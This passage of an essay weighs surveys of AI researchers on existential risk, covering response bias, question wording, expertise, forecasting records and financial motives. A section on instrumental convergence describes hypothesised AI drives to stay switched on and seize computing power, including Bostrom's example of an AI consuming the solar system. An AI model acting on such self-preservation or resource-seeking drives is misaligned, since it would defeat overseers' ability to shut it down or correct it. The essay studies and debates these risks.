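O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a "corrective" to the AI safety field's interest in long-term, speculative dangers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The 3.4% slightly understates worry about AI escaping human control, because related answers went into other categories. For example, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" counted under "safety". Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears add up to 12%. The true share must be somewhat lower, because one answer could fall into several of these categories and some answers about advanced AI may not express fear. So on the most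 generous count, roughly one researcher in nine or ten put a worry of this kind first.

No single worry was common by this measure. Existential risk got 3.4%, but bias got only 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, and few people would conclude that researchers don't take those two seriously. The ranking does help the skeptics, because more respondents chose hype than extinction, which fits what Bengio said of his field in 2015.

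### How both results can be true

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who fill in both questionnaires, 50 put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. When asked for their greatest worry, 11 of the 100 name malicious use, 10 misuse, 9 misinformation and, further down the list, 3 extinction. So at least 47 of the 50 who put the chance at 5% or more name something else, without contradicting themselves. A person can worry more about fake videos, which they think are certain and already doing damage, than about a one-in-twenty chance of extinction some decades away.

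AI Impacts also found this pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The similarity between the two surveys' rankings is evidence against the view that they describe different populations of researchers.

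The AI Impacts result refutes the claim that no real AI researchers are worried. It also refutes the claim that few are, if "worried" means seeing a chance of catastrophe too large to ignore. The UCL result supports a narrower version of the objection, that few researchers worry most about extinction. That version gives outsiders little comfort, because half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

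A 5% chance of extinction works out to about 400 million expected deaths at today's population. A skeptic might find it strange that so few researchers put extinction first if they really believed in odds like that. Perhaps people don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. Or perhaps many respondents had no settled belief and entered 5% because the form required a number.

### Disputes over method

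O'Donovan and colleagues suspect the second. They object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and made them put a probability on it. In their view this "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty". Their point about diversity is hard to accept, because Grace and colleagues report and emphasize a very wide spread of answers. Their point about uncertainty is stronger, since readers can't tell from a single number how firmly a researcher holds that estimate.

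AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, every AI policy already rests on somebody's guess about the future. Second, people had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Researchers' forecasts can refute that claim without being accurate. AI Impacts also rejects the suggestion that 5% stands for some far smaller number, because a person who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would have typed 0 or 1. It acknowledges, however, that the questions combine extinction with "severe disempowerment", and that many respondents may have had the latter in mind.

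In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, criticised the survey for asking leading questions. The complaint fits the question about long-run outcomes, in which respondents had to assume that machines will outdo people at everything. A researcher who thinks this will never happen still has to divide 100% among the possible consequences. But the three wordings of the extinction question don't include this assumption, and their medians were just as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. A long questionnaire about superhuman machines might still make people gloomier. AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

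Non-response bias is the more serious worry, because 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. If people who fear AI were more likely to take part, the medians would be too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Some could have found out by opening the survey, and about 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything. But 95% of those who answered a question reached the end, which would be surprising if the questions about extinction were driving skeptics away. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, gave the same median of 5%.

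This last point rules out the explanation that committed worriers produced the result, but people who find the whole subject silly may still have ignored the invitations. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on the risk figures is unclear, because expecting powerful AI can make people hopeful or afraid. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

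*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how a strongly self-selected group answers. It put a version of the first extinction wording to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but the AI Impacts respondents clearly did not answer like people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

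None of this matters much for the strong form of the objection. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents, or more than 1,500 published AI researchers, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower chance, these researchers would still be about one in twelve of everyone AI Impacts reached. That proportion would support the weaker claim that few are worried, but nobody has any evidence that the non-respondents would all have answered that way.

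AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem, because it had a much lower response rate, no payment for respondents and no reported attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. However, their main finding could hold despite a good deal of bias, because existential risk's share would have to triple to match that of malicious use, the leading worry.

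Both surveys also predate the past two years of progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, so the two figures give only a rough measure of any trend. But a majority for slowing or stopping is very different from the agreement Alexander described in 2015.

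## Does building AI make someone an expert on its dangers?

Even if no AI researchers were worried, that would reassure outsiders only if researchers were good judges of machines that nobody has built yet. Readers argued about this in the comments on Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex post. One commenter compared worried researchers to astrophysicists hoping for life on Mars, in effect calling insiders biased. Alexander replied that he didn't object to people distrusting AI researchers as biased, as long as they didn't also distrust everyone else as ignorant, "because otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". A reader called Steve Johnson answered that the two charges are independent and that both groups "could well be untrustworthy for different reasons".

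Johnson is right that it can be consistent to doubt one person for ignorance and another for bias, just as a jury can doubt one witness because she wasn't wearing her glasses and another because he is the defendant's brother. But these charges can easily become a way of never listening, as Alexander says. Anyone who calls Hawking ignorant and Russell biased, but quotes LeCun without asking about bias, is judging experts by their conclusions. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, wrote that people who trust nobody should say so "rather than making up separate excuses for everyone".

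Johnson trusted researchers who produce working AI more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he thought produced only speculation. But he also wrote that nobody is an AI expert, because nobody has defined intelligence. If so, Ng and LeCun aren't experts on superintelligence either, and their lack of worry is no reason for others to feel reassured. Alexander's list and the objection then both fail, and people have to judge the arguments themselves.

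### What researchers know about the arguments

Many AI researchers have had little exposure to those arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the people emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most of those emailed had published at a leading machine learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

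Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, since the figures add up to 120%. The two views don't necessarily conflict. LeCun took much the same position in 2015, when he called an AI uprising very unlikely but still wanted precautions.

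Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goal is. One such subgoal is staying switched on, because an agent can't finish its job if it is switched off. Another is getting more computing power, which helps with almost any job. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) retells an extreme example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof. Instrumental convergence answers Etzioni's remark that smart computers won't create their own goals, since the one goal they start with is enough to produce others. It also casts doubt on the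 belief, held by 35% of Field's respondents, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the paper's own figures, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The idea may also be more familiar than its name, because 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

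The least concerned respondents knew the least about these ideas. Scalable oversight, another term on Field's list, means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

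If that is correct, the objection's inference is weaker, because many unworried researchers haven't looked into the risks. But knowing about instrumental convergence is weakly correlated with thinking the risks are overstated (−0.23), and explains only about 5% of the variation in that view. Safety researchers alone may account for much of this correlation, since they know the vocabulary from their work and mostly reject the claim that the risks are overstated.

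Such a correlation may arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry learn the arguments, while those who find the subject silly never pick up the vocabulary. Theologians know the arguments for God's existence better than most people and are more likely to believe in God, but few atheists would change their minds on hearing that.

An experiment could separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements about AI before and after. Three passages were warnings: Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, on the alignment problem; an older piece by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned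 neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was not statistically significant. Participants rated Russell's passage the most favourably.

This is weak evidence against the view that knowledge produces concern. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and each spent less than five minutes on it. Groups of 22 would be far too small to detect a shift like the half point Alexander found when he tested essays on AI risk.

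People who study the danger full-time are much more worried than other researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled leading figures in AI safety and related fields before they attended, and 59 agreed to let their answers be published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, so some of that may reflect nuclear war or other causes. Still, the lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among ordinary researchers for most versions of the AI Impacts questions. The same two explanations apply here. These 59 people know the arguments as well as anyone does, but most of them also decided that the risk was serious enough to build a career around, and people who put it at 1% would mostly have chosen other work.

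The AI Impacts survey shows a milder version of this pattern. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. They warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

Experience of building AI, however, makes little difference to how worried people are. In the same survey, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with over twenty years in their current field. The veterans are somewhat less worried, but the gap is much smaller than we would expect if building AI taught people that the danger was imaginary.

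### How well researchers forecast AI

Researchers' predictions about the technology itself are easier to check. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when an AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and solve one "without more input from humans". The question's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast, which Grace and colleagues reported in January 2024, was a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050.

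OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, quotes OpenAI's statement that its agents found the solution about 88 hours after they started. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year, and Willison reports his complaint that OpenAI began only after hearing about their progress.

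In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians have run those checks successfully. Because a mathematician worked on it, this proof fits the wording of the survey question less well than the Navier–Stokes proof does. It does show that a machine can help solve the problem without destroying the solar system, though it doesn't refute Bostrom, whose example was about a far more powerful machine with a single goal.

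A forecast of even odds by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result can't prove it wrong. Other people did no better. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The AI researchers weren't unusually bad at forecasting, but they had no special foresight about their own technology.

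Their forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to outperform human workers at every task, and another group when machines would be able to do so at every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, about 70 years later.

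The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time. It is hard to see how either difference could explain a 70-year gap. Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts about tasks. People who gave the number of years until the chance reached 50% put that point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away.

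Estimates of risk may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, a gap about as large as that between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The lower answers came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

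AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. It also argues that if reflection made people cut their estimates so drastically, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject would give lower figures than the rest, and they don't. But people who are already concerned are more likely to think about the subject, which weakens this last argument.

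Karger and colleagues also compared AI experts with superforecasters. The experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Someone who values a record of good predictions over knowledge of AI should prefer the lower number. But superforecasters earned that record mostly on questions about ordinary events over a few months or years, and their 10% for the Millennium problems suggests it may not carry over to AI.

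Researchers who underestimated the speed of AI progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. They answered the survey question about long-run outcomes on the assumption that superhuman machines would exist, so a mistake about the date needn't affect their answers. Faster progress leaves less time to find safeguards, which is a reason to raise the estimate of danger, but it could also bring AI systems that help to find them. Only the question about extinction within 100 years depends directly on speed, and an earlier arrival would probably raise that estimate.

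The mathematical results could also mean less than they seem to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI disaster for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams, by contrast, suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". In that case, researchers may still be right about the rest, even though they were wrong about mathematics.

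### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They have a good case. Insurers can price flood cover because there have been many floods, and engineers can calculate when a bridge will fail from a well-tested theory of materials. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, and no theory predicts how often people would lose control of one. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and writing that judgement as "5%" makes it look like a measurement. Averaging thousands of such judgements reduces errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares, and the 27-year forecast for a Millennium-type problem was itself an average.

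AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses anyway. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable estimate as an estimate of zero, but it doesn't show that AI researchers guess better than other people. AI Impacts says the right response to these numbers is often to study the problem urgently and more carefully, not to base policy on the exact figures.

The unreliability matters more for some policies than for others. Paying for safety research makes sense whether the risk is 1% or 20%, since it costs little compared with what is at stake. Prohibiting superintelligence would mean giving up enormous possible benefits, so the case for it depends much more on the size of the risk.

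### Who gains from worry and who gains from calm

Bias can come from money as well as from self-selection. When the head of an AI company warns that its technology could end humanity, he also tells investors that the technology is very powerful. Strict rules can also help a large company if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. These are fair reasons to discount the chief executives who signed the CAIS statement, but neither applies to a university professor like Russell. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but he is unlikely to be promoting the company, since he wants labs to stop much of their research.

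People who study AI risk for a living also have an interest in the risk being real. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts says that it had little reason to please anybody because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The 59 safety leaders also did not ask for more spending on every risk. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, and they wanted considerably more spent on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

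Researchers who dismiss the danger have interests as well. A pause would stop their work, and public alarm could bring rules that slow it. An older worry is funding. Alexander's 2015 post quotes a Slate article in which LeCun complains that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades". According to the article, research budgets often suffer harsh cuts when AI falls short of inflated expectations. A researcher who remembers those cuts has a reason to play down all talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful.

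These motives don't show that anyone is wrong, and the one available test found little evidence of them. If salaries shaped opinions, researchers at companies should answer differently from researchers at universities, but Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. The comparison can't rule out a motive that both groups share, such as wanting AI research to continue, though that would make their estimates too low.
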